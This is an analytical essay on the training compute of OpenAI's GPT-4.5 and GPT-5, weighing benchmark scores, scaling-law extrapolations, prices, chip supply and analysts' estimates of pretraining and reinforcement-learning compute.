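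The reasoning model o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, GPT-4o solved about 3 on average, GPT-4.5 solved 11, and o3-mini solved about 26. GPT-4.5's score was a large improvement, at four times GPT-4o's, but it was less than half of o3-mini's.

The coding results are harder to interpret. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a codebase and a bug description and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. Scores depend heavily on the prompts and tools the tester provides. The 61.0 percent for o3-mini was OpenAI's best internal result. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* listed o3-mini at 49.3 percent and GPT-4.5 still at 38.0, so o3-mini's lead was either 23 points or 11, depending on which of its scores is used. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs,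 GPT-4.5 came first, completing work worth $186,125, compared with $138,750 for GPT-4o and $89,625 for o3-mini.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, ran quick experiments on an early version of GPT-4.5. It estimated that the model could complete tasks about 30 minutes long half the time, and placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

The improvement in conversation was modest. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the type of question. Interconnects reported that most people preferred GPT-4o's writing in Karpathy's public polls comparing the two models.

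### What a scaling law implies for a tenfold increase

OpenAI fitted a scaling law for GPT-4, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its training compute, C. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the first term by 10ᵇ, and because b is a small negative number, the loss falls a little. The next tenfold increase shrinks that term by the same proportion, so the loss never drops suddenly if a model follows the law exactly.

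The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours, a podcast, that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. A million is six tenfold increases in a row, so each of them multiplies the error by the sixth root of one half:

(1/2)^(1/6) ≈ 0.89

By this rule, ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11 percent, and a hundred times the compute, the usual step between whole version numbers, reduces it by about 21 percent.

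How much a lower loss raises a test score depends on the test. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of the steps in a calculation wrong, and a larger model gets 8.9 percent wrong. The score rises from 90 to 91 percent on single-step problems, and from 12 to 16 percent on problems with 20 steps that must all be right. Both gains would look small at a product launch. But loss is not literally a rate of wrong steps, and some abilities improve much faster than the average. GPT-4.5 missed 39 percent fewer SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o, perhaps because the loss averages over all text, most of which is easy to predict, while SimpleQA questions are about rare facts.

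Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares models of many sizes on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA with four options per question. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On difficult problems from the MATH mathematics test, the rise is about 17 points, but the scores vary much more around the trend.

GPT-4.5 used 5 to 23 times as much compute as GPT-4o, based on the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 and Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. If GPQA scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4.5 should have scored 8 to 16 points higher than GPT-4o, but it scored 18 points higher.

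A difference of a few points on this test means little, because scores vary by that much. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's score rose from about 46 to 54 percent when it changed only how it extracted the chosen option from the model's answer. GPT-4.5 scored 71.4 percent at launch and 69.5 percent in OpenAI's April table. Even comparing GPT-4.5's lower score with GPT-4o's higher one leaves a gain of more than 15 points. On this test, the extra compute therefore raised the score about as much as earlier increases in compute had.

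### Chow's test of the trend

Trevor Chow, the analyst who writes as tmychow, made a broader check of the same kind in April 2025. Chow needed models that differed in pretraining compute and little else, which are hard to find, and used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. These range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months of each other, so Chow assumed that Meta's methods had barely improved between the first and the last.

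Chow fitted a curve relating the Llama models' pretraining compute to their scores on a set of benchmarks. He then extended it to GPT-4.5's compute, which he put at ten times his estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. He found that GPT-4.5's actual scores were on or above the extended curve.

Chow also tried a second version, which started from GPT-4's own scores and used the Llama curve only for the rate of improvement. Because two years separated the models, this version used Chow's figure for GPT-4.5's effective compute, 160 times GPT-4's. Its expected scores were very similar to the first version's.

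Epoch AI's figures for GPQA Diamond allow a rough rerun of both. The largest Llama model scored 51 percent with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chow's figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.6 times as much compute, so at 12 points per tenfold increase the first version gives:

51 + 12 × log₁₀(6.6) ≈ 61 percent

GPT-4, in its version of June 2023, scored 33 percent. The second version gives:

33 + 12 × log₁₀(160) ≈ 59 percent

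GPT-4.5's score of about 70 percent is well above both. Part of the excess comes from differences in testing, since GPT-4o scored 49 percent when Epoch AI tested it and 54 percent when OpenAI did. Subtracting that 5-point difference still leaves GPT-4.5 above the line.

The approach has several weaknesses. It extends the curve to more than six times the compute of the largest Llama model, and a slowdown could begin anywhere in that range. It also relies on only eight models, whose scores are noisy. Epoch AI credits the 70-billion-parameter models of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with the same training compute, yet the first scored 38 percent and the second 45. The newer 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the older one, scoring 25 percent compared with 30. These differences could be chance, but each is around half the gain expected from a tenfold increase in compute.

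The second version also depends on Chow's assumption that efficiency grew by a factor of 4 each year. If it had grown by a factor of only 1.5, the expected score would drop to 49 percent, and GPT-4.5 would look far better than the trend.

A reader of Chow's essay raised the more serious objection that comparisons across generations are hard to interpret without the base models, because post-training had become more effective since GPT-4 and perhaps more focused on the tests that developers report. If OpenAI's post-training was better than Meta's, GPT-4.5 could be above the Llama curve even if the last tenfold increase in pretraining had achieved little.

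OpenAI's 2024 methods are unlikely to account for all of GPT-4.5's lead, because they did not lift GPT-4o above the Llama line. A model on that line trained with GPT-4o's compute, between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would score 44 to 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-4o scored 49 percent in the same series of tests. Only comparing the base models could settle the question, and OpenAI has not released them.

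### Price and withdrawal

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to its *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output.

These prices were less extraordinary by the standards of 2023. As Interconnects pointed out, the standard version of GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60 at launch, and the version that could read longer texts had cost twice that. Customers had since become used to steep price cuts, which OpenAI achieved partly by making its models smaller. OpenAI also lacked the chips to serve GPT-4.5 widely, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. As a result, although paying developers had access from the first day, only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it in ChatGPT at first.

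OpenAI's original system card included the line "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which the company removed within hours. The line came from the section on dangerous capabilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. According to the next sentence, GPT-4.5 had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with OpenAI's reasoning models and scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of those dangerous capabilities. The line was accurate in that context, but read alone it sounded like an admission that the company's largest model was second-rate. Interconnects rejected the label because the public had never been able to test a bigger model, but agreed that the release was not exciting.

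On 14 April 2025, 46 days after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API, the interface through which developers build on its models. It had warned at launch that it might do so. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 14 July 2025 as the shutdown date and GPT-4.1 as the recommended replacement. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance in many important areas at much lower cost and with less delay. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and the chips serving it weren't available for training the next model. A spokesperson quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5* said the company was withdrawing it "to prioritize building future models".

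GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. It was much better than GPT-4.5 at coding, scoring 54.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's text gives its lead on that test as 26.6 points, but the two models' scores differ by only 16.6. GPT-4.5 was still ahead on GPQA, by 69.5 to 66.3 percent, and on OpenAI's hardest instruction-following test, by 54.0 to 49.1. In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer called GPT-4.5 "far far better" and offered to pay more for it.

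Paying ChatGPT users kept access to GPT-4.5 for another year. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT as well, on 27 June. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list it among older models "with limited usage".

### The dispute over pretraining

Many people took GPT-4.5 as confirmation of newspaper reports from autumn 2024 that AI companies were no longer gaining enough from larger pretraining runs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cited two former OpenAI employees who said the company had originally meant the model to be GPT-5. The model never showed the across-the-board improvement that name would have required.

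The most damaging evidence came from coding, where GPT-4.5 gained only 7 points over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released the same week, scored 62.3 percent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than even the previous Claude Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

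The scaling law could still hold under this pessimistic reading. It describes how well a model predicts text, which can keep improving while the gains matter less and less to users. GPT-4 had already learned from an enormous amount of writing. If the text OpenAI added for GPT-4.5 was less informative, the loss could have fallen as expected without much benefit to someone fixing software.

The optimistic reading was that pretraining had produced the predicted gains, and that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong models. When GPT-4 came out, users naturally compared it with GPT-3.5. Two years later, they compared GPT-4.5 with several generations of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and reasoning models, which had improved through better data and post-training, without a larger pretraining run. GPT-4.5 was also only half a version step up in compute, so it was unlikely to repeat the leap from GPT-3.5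 to GPT-4.

Chow's test supported this view, as did the statement by OpenAI's Mark Chen that the model had matched the company's internal prediction. The newsletter The Batch similarly concluded in *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini* that more parameters and data still brought gains, but that the cost per token made the model impractical for most purposes. Interconnects suspected that OpenAI had already used GPT-4.5 to train the latest version of GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it did, GPT-4o gained some of its ability from GPT-4.5, and the gap between the two models understates what the larger training run achieved.

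Optimists had to explain why OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as its smaller models. Cost is a plausible reason. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it replies, which would cost $1.50 per question at GPT-4.5's rate and 10 cents at GPT-4o's. Pessimists could fairly reply that a large training run is a poor investment if it produces a model too expensive to improve by the most effective known method.

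The optimists had the stronger case on whether pretraining still improved models at the usual rate. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o had similar post-training, and GPT-4.5 won on every test in the table. Where there is an earlier trend to compare with, its margins fit that trend. The pessimists were right that scaling up pretraining was poor value in early 2025, when OpenAI could get larger gains in mathematics and coding from a much smaller model. How long that would last depended on the price of running large models, which Interconnects expected to fall. It predicted that within about a year most models in use would be as large as GPT-4.5, and fast.

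## GPT-5: the evidence for a smaller run

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a set of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them for each message. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3. Estimates of GPT-5's training compute mostly concern gpt-5-thinking, because they include a large amount of reinforcement learning.

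OpenAI published no compute figure for GPT-5. The system card lists broad kinds of training data and says the reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but it gives no parameter or token counts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) adds only that the company trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", a phrase it also used for GPT-4.5.

Some forecasters had expected a very large run. Before the release, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* described GPT-5 as most likely GPT-4.5, or a new base model of similar size, with reasoning training on top. It forecast that the run would cost about $2 billion and use 10²⁷ FLOP, about 20 times Epoch AI's later compute estimate.

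### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI placed GPT-5's training compute between GPT-4's and GPT-4.5's. In its September essay, Epoch AI wrote that GPT-4.5 had "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5, but gave no number for GPT-5. Later that autumn, its median estimate for GPT-5 was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over twice GPT-4's compute and about a fifth of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

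The total depends on two quantities:

training compute = pretraining compute × (1 + r)

Here r is the compute for reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute. Epoch AI let r range from 10 to 200 percent. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is √(0.1 × 2), or about 45 percent. Working backwards from the median total gives the pretraining compute:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.45 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its table of large models, a figure it inferred from test scores. The median estimate for GPT-5 is therefore about as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o used, plus nearly half that amount for reinforcement learning.

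The range for r is wide because developers were scaling reinforcement learning very quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, starting from 1 percent in September 2024, r would reach 10 percent after four months, 100 percent after eight and 200 percent after a little over nine. If the growth had continued for the eleven months to GPT-5's release, r would have been about 560 percent, and GPT-5's total training compute would have equalled the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

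That is unlikely, since OpenAI had to finish training well before the release. Other developers were also using far less. The SemiAnalysis article *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts post-training at under 5 percent of pretraining compute for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and around 5 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Kourabi and Patel consider OpenAI the company that had relied most on reinforcement learning, so its share was probably higher.

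The table shows how the total, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, changes with each input. In the same units, GPT-4's total is 2.1, and GPT-4.5's has a middle value of 23 and an 80 percent range of 13 to 40.

| Pretraining compute | r = 10% | r = 45% | r = 100% | r = 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 3.5 (implied by the median for GPT-5) | 3.9 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
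| 5 (top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o) | 5.5 | 7.2 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 (Nesov's figure for GPT-4o) | 11 | 14.5 | 20 | 30 |

With Epoch AI's inputs, GPT-5 reaches GPT-4.5's range only if pretraining and reinforcement learning compute are both near their maximum. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, extends a factor of 2.2 on either side of its midpoint. If GPT-5's pretraining compute is equally uncertain, and 10 to 200 percent is an 80 percent range for r, the method used for GPT-4.5's range gives GPT-5's total an 80 percent range of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chance that GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 is then about 4 percent.

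This figure assumes that GPT-5's pretraining was on roughly the same scale as GPT-4o's, and it relies on the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute based on the chips used to train it. Epoch AI's table of large models lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make it barely larger than GPT-5. But that number comes from test scores, which are weaker evidence than the chips.

### Price, speed and factual recall

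GPT-5's price suggests a model much smaller than GPT-4.5. *GPT-5*, a reference page on the model's specifications, lists it at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5 cost 60 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output.

GPT-5's input price of $1.25 per million tokens gives a rough upper limit on its number of active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 250 billion active parameters needs 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per million input tokens. An H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization takes about ten and a half minutes, which costs 35 cents at $2 per chip-hour. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimate that leading developers earn gross margins of over 60 percent on their API sales. If that holds for GPT-5's input tokens, costs are at most 50 cents per million, enough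 for about 360 billion active parameters. Outsiders' guesses for GPT-4.5 were around 600 billion. GPT-5 could exceed the 360 billion limit if OpenAI accepted a lower margin on input tokens.

Speed gives a similar result. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 produced 122 tokens per second. A server must read a model's active parameters from memory for each token. At one byte per parameter, a model with 250 billion active parameters would require reading about 30 trillion bytes per second, slightly more than a server with eight H100s can manage. A model with 100 billion would require 12 trillion. The larger model remains possible because newer servers connect many more chips and some techniques produce several tokens per reading.

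Factual recall gives some evidence of how much text OpenAI used, which price and speed do not, because both a larger model and more pretraining text tend to improve it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported 46 percent for gpt-5-main and 44 percent for the latest GPT-4o. The reasoning models were also close, at 55 percent for gpt-5-thinking and 54 percent for o3. GPT-4.5 had scored 62.5 percent at its launch. If GPT-5 had had a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4o, it would probably have recalled noticeably more facts. The scores don't rule out such a run, because OpenAI could have spent the extra compute on mathematics and code, which teach a model few of the facts in SimpleQA.

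### Chips and timing

OpenAI's chip supply is strong evidence against a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would need at least 200,000. At 40 percent utilization, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months to complete it. Transformer also cites an estimate that 44 percent of OpenAI's compute was already going to users.

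The same evidence does little to show whether GPT-5 was larger than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already completed one run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, and Microsoft kept adding chips for OpenAI. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the Arizona site reached about 130,000 GPUs, including two buildings of Nvidia's newer GB200s in 2025. A second run of the same size was therefore feasible.

A remark from Microsoft points more directly to a smaller run. In November 2025, Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI business, gave a tour of the new Fairwater data center in Atlanta. Dwarkesh Patel recorded it in *Satya Nadella*. Guthrie said the site "would effectively be a 10x increase from what GPT-5 was trained with". Lee's figure for the whole site is 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. A tenth of that capacity would produce about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, almost exactly Epoch AI's median for the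 whole of GPT-5. At that rate, a run equal to the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 would take nearly five months.

Guthrie's comparison may have been loose. He had just said that Microsoft tries to increase training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, so his tenfold figure could be the company's target rather than a measurement. He also described a cluster's capacity without saying how long OpenAI had used it.

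### A base model from GPT-4o's time

If OpenAI built GPT-5 on an existing base model, the size of its pretraining run depends on which model that was. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run "that was broadly deployed for a new frontier model since GPT-4o". This claim is compatible with the release of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI never offered as widely as its main models. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel went further and named GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the whole GPT-5 series. They attributed all of OpenAI's progress over 18 months to post-training.

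Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, and neither explains how the firm knows. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, a Chinese article about a later OpenAI model, pointed out in August 2026 that OpenAI had never confirmed the claim. It also describes the claim more loosely, saying that the models are built on base models from GPT-4o's era. Under this version, OpenAI could have extended or modified the original model, for example by training it further on newer text.

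OpenAI has reused an older base model at least once. Michelle Pokrass, who works there, said in a 2025 interview that the standard version of GPT-4.1 was an older pretrained model with new later stages of training. A shared base would also explain the nearly identical SimpleQA scores of GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. But OpenAI had 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, ample compute, and better designs for handling long texts efficiently. Those are good reasons to train a new base model, even one of the same size.

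Reuse would also mean that the same pretraining run is counted in the totals for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Only the later training would be new compute in GPT-5. At Epoch AI's median, with r at 45 percent, that is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4's entire run.

Sharing a base model with GPT-4o would not prove that GPT-5 took less total training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4o took 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov believes, reinforcement learning that used 130 percent as much compute as pretraining would bring GPT-5's total up to the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

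### Nesov's overtrained model

Nesov objected to the inference that GPT-5 was cheap to train because it was small. He accepted that it was probably small, but described a possible version that would still have cost about $1 billion to train. He did not claim that OpenAI had built this version.

The calculation starts with a model that balances parameters and text. Llama 3's largest version, a dense model, used about 40 tokens per parameter. Nesov triples this to 120 for a mixture of experts in which each token uses one in eight parameters. With N active parameters and 120N tokens, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a size that the clusters of 2023 could manage, gives:

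6 × N × 120N = 5 × 10²⁵, so N ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹

That is a model with 260 billion active parameters and about 2 trillion in total, trained on 31 trillion tokens. Nesov then considers training the same model on ten times as much text, using the larger clusters of 2024. Pretraining would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 310 trillion tokens, but the finished model would be no more expensive to serve.

With 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, pretraining would take 100,000 H100s about 73 days, or 175 million chip-hours. Nesov assumes that OpenAI spent as much chip time on reinforcement learning, which doubles the total to 350 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $700 million to $1.05 billion.

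A chip-hour yields fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends most of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. In a comparison of R&D and training costs, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning gets a little under half as many FLOP from each chip-hour. Nesov's model would then total about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Under the same assumptions and with 16-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's median for GPT-5 comes to about 86 million chip-hours, or $170 million at $2 per chip-hour.

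The weakest part of the scenario is the amount of text it requires, 300 trillion tokens, which Nesov himself called unlikely. In its defence, he inferred that OpenAI had used 100 to 200 trillion tokens to train gpt-oss-120b, a small model whose parameters it had published that same week. He also argued that OpenAI could reach 300 trillion by repeating a plausible amount of natural text five times.

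Nesov also argued that OpenAI spent something like $8 billion on training compute while it was developing GPT-5, so if the final run was cheap, the money must have gone somewhere else. It probably went mostly on experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's R&D compute, which includes experiments as well as final runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even GPT-4.5's run, at the middle estimate of $390 million, cost only 8 percent of the 2024 figure, so a budget that size doesn't require an expensive final run.

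### What would settle the question

Epoch AI's account and Nesov's both describe a model that is cheap to run, so GPT-5's price and speed are consistent with either. The accounts differ on how many tokens OpenAI trained the model on and whether the base model was new.

Proof that GPT-5 used GPT-4o's original base model would rule out Nesov's scenario. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, around the time GPT-4.5's training began, so it had trained GPT-4o, the smaller model, before it could use 100,000 H100s for a single job. Researchers could look for a shared base by testing how accurately GPT-5 answers questions about events from each month. Its accuracy should be about even across most of the period before its cutoff if it was newly pretrained, but much lower for the later months if OpenAI had updated an older model with a smaller amount of recent text.

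A token count from OpenAI would settle most of the remaining doubt. To match the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, with r at 45 percent, a model would need about 260 trillion tokens of pretraining if it had 100 billion active parameters, or about 106 trillion if it had 250 billion. *GPT-5*, a page on the site LifeArchitect, gives guesses of about 114 trillion tokens and 300 billion to 3 trillion total parameters. At 114 trillion tokens, GPT-5's run would have been slightly larger than GPT-4.5's if the model had 250 billion active parameters, and less than half as large if it had 100 billion.

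GPT-5 could therefore have used more training compute than GPT-4.5 without the extreme overtraining that Nesov described. The calculation that gave this a 4 percent chance leaves out the possibility of a new, mid-sized base model trained on 100 trillion tokens or more, so 4 percent is too low. A smaller run is still considerably more likely. It fits the factual recall scores, Guthrie's comparison and SemiAnalysis's account of the base model, although none of the three would be convincing alone.

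### Counting synthetic data

Even if OpenAI released a full set of figures, it would be unclear whether GPT-5's total should include a larger model's compute if that model wrote some of GPT-5's training text. Epoch AI raises this question in its September essay.

OpenAI did use such synthetic data. Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, reports that the company was turning to model-written text, especially for code, as human-written text ran short. The summary doesn't name the models or say how much of their text OpenAI used.

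One option is to count only the compute used to write the text. A model with 600 billion active parameters, a common guess for GPT-4.5, would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. That would raise Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 by about a quarter. If OpenAI kept only one draft in ten, the writing would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5's total would rise to 1.7 × 10²⁶, within the range for GPT-4.5.

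There is a good argument for including this compute. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes text and learns from the best of it, and the compute used for all of that writing counts as training compute. Leaving out the same work when another model does it beforehand is only a convention.

GPT-5's total could also include the entire training run of a larger model that wrote training text for it. If GPT-4.5 wrote the text, the total would be GPT-5's own 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP plus GPT-4.5's 2.3 × 10²⁶. This is useful for estimating how much compute a developer would need to create GPT-5 from nothing. It is less useful for comparing successive training runs, because a model could never have a smaller total than the one that wrote its training text, and the same run would count again for every model that learned from it. The usual practice of counting each run once is better for that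 comparison, and by that count GPT-5's run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

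## Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute

OpenAI has not said that GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, let alone explained why. The fullest explanation comes from Epoch AI, which argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with much less compute. In its account, post-training used so little compute that OpenAI could multiply it many times without adding much to the total, and new methods for training reasoning models had made post-training unusually productive. Epoch inferred this from public evidence about costs, chips and competitors. OpenAI's executives have confirmed parts of the background, such as an early bet on reasoning and a shortage of chips, but not the decision to train GPT-5 on less compute.

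### The price of a tripling

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, the usual ratio before reasoning models. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI argues that with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining did. If so, the developer gets at least as much improvement for one percent of the price.

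The advantage shrinks each time the developer triples post-training. After four triplings, post-training costs $162 million, and a fifth would add $324 million, nearly as much as tripling pretraining.

Epoch AI also describes the gain as a saving. By its estimate, reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still reach the same performance. It gives this example:

older methods: $200 million + $2 million = $202 million

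reasoning methods: $20 million + $2 million = $22 million

Post-training costs $2 million in both cases, but the reasoning methods improve the model much more for the same money. The total cost falls by a factor of about nine.

These sums are illustrative, and Epoch AI's own guess for GPT-4.5 is higher, at slightly under $500 million. If pretraining cost $450 million and post-training $4.5 million, the same tenfold cut would save $405 million instead of $180 million.

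GPT-5 cost far more than the example's $22 million to train. Epoch AI's median estimate of its training compute implies a cost of about $170 million. Reinforcement learning accounts for roughly half of that cost but less than a third of the FLOP, because it uses chips less efficiently. The example shows the cost of matching GPT-4.5, but OpenAI wanted to beat it and kept adding post-training for as long as that was worthwhile.

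### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The factor of ten comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores across OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9.

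Epoch AI repeated the calculation with two mathematics tests, other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute of the OpenAI models.

The curve probably understates the gain. OpenAI's larger models also had better training methods, so some of the improvement that the curve attributes to compute came from those methods. Matching o1 with compute alone would therefore take more compute than the curve suggests. Epoch AI also had few models to work with and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

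Replacing pretraining with reasoning saves compute in training, but part of that saving is offset because the model uses more compute on every question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on. Epoch AI found that the longer thinking and the reasoning training contributed about equally to the gain. If the two effects multiply to a tenfold gain, each contributes a factor of about three.

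Reasoning also helps much more with some tasks than with others. It brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, and hardly any on a test of identifying where photographs were taken or on one of writing fiction. GPT-4.5 also remained better than GPT-5 at factual recall. The tenfold saving is a fair summary for mathematics and science questions, but it doesn't mean reasoning can replace nine tenths of pretraining in general.

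### Why not post-train GPT-4.5

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4.5 around September 2024, according to Epoch AI. It could have given that model the same reasoning training, so the low cost of post-training does not by itself explain why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller. Epoch AI's explanation is that scaling post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive with a large model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Microsoft's small model Phi-4-reasoning trained this way for 90 steps, making 8 attempts at each of 64 problems per step, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. These attempts produced around 460 million tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with scores close to o1's, generated about 2 trillion tokens during its reinforcement learning.

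Those 2 trillion tokens give an idea of what GPT-4.5 would have needed. At 600 billion active parameters, a common guess for its size, the usual formula gives:

6 × 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only about 3 percent of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's training compute. But at 10 percent utilization, which is typical of reinforcement learning, it would take 40,000 H100s three weeks and cost about $40 million. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need a sixth of the compute, or three and a half days on the same chips.

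OpenAI could easily do one run of this kind, but it would have had more difficulty doing the repeated trials needed to find out which problems, scoring rules and settings work. Ten full-size trials in succession would take seven months with the larger model and five weeks with the smaller one. Developers do most of their testing on small models, so the real difference was probably less extreme. But the GPT-4.5 team had found that some changes help a small model and fail on a large one, which limits how much of the testing can be done on small models.

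Good training problems were also scarce. A problem is useful only if a program can reliably check the answer and the model solves it only some of the time. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where experts disagree about quality, as in creative writing, and works best in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Even in those fields, training can require a very large number of problems. If DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 10,000 tokens and it made 8 attempts at each problem, generating 2 trillion tokens would take 25 million problems, counting repeats. A developer can reuse problems, but a model learns little from one it already solves every time.

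The shortage of problems also helps explain why OpenAI didn't keep post-training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 implies about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. Reaching GPT-4.5's 2.3 × 10²⁶ with the same pretraining would have taken almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, about 13 times as much as that estimate implies.

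OpenAI was also short of time. Many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes the delays that followed. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the project was late and straining OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025 Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap, and in April he postponed GPT-5 again and released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, instead.

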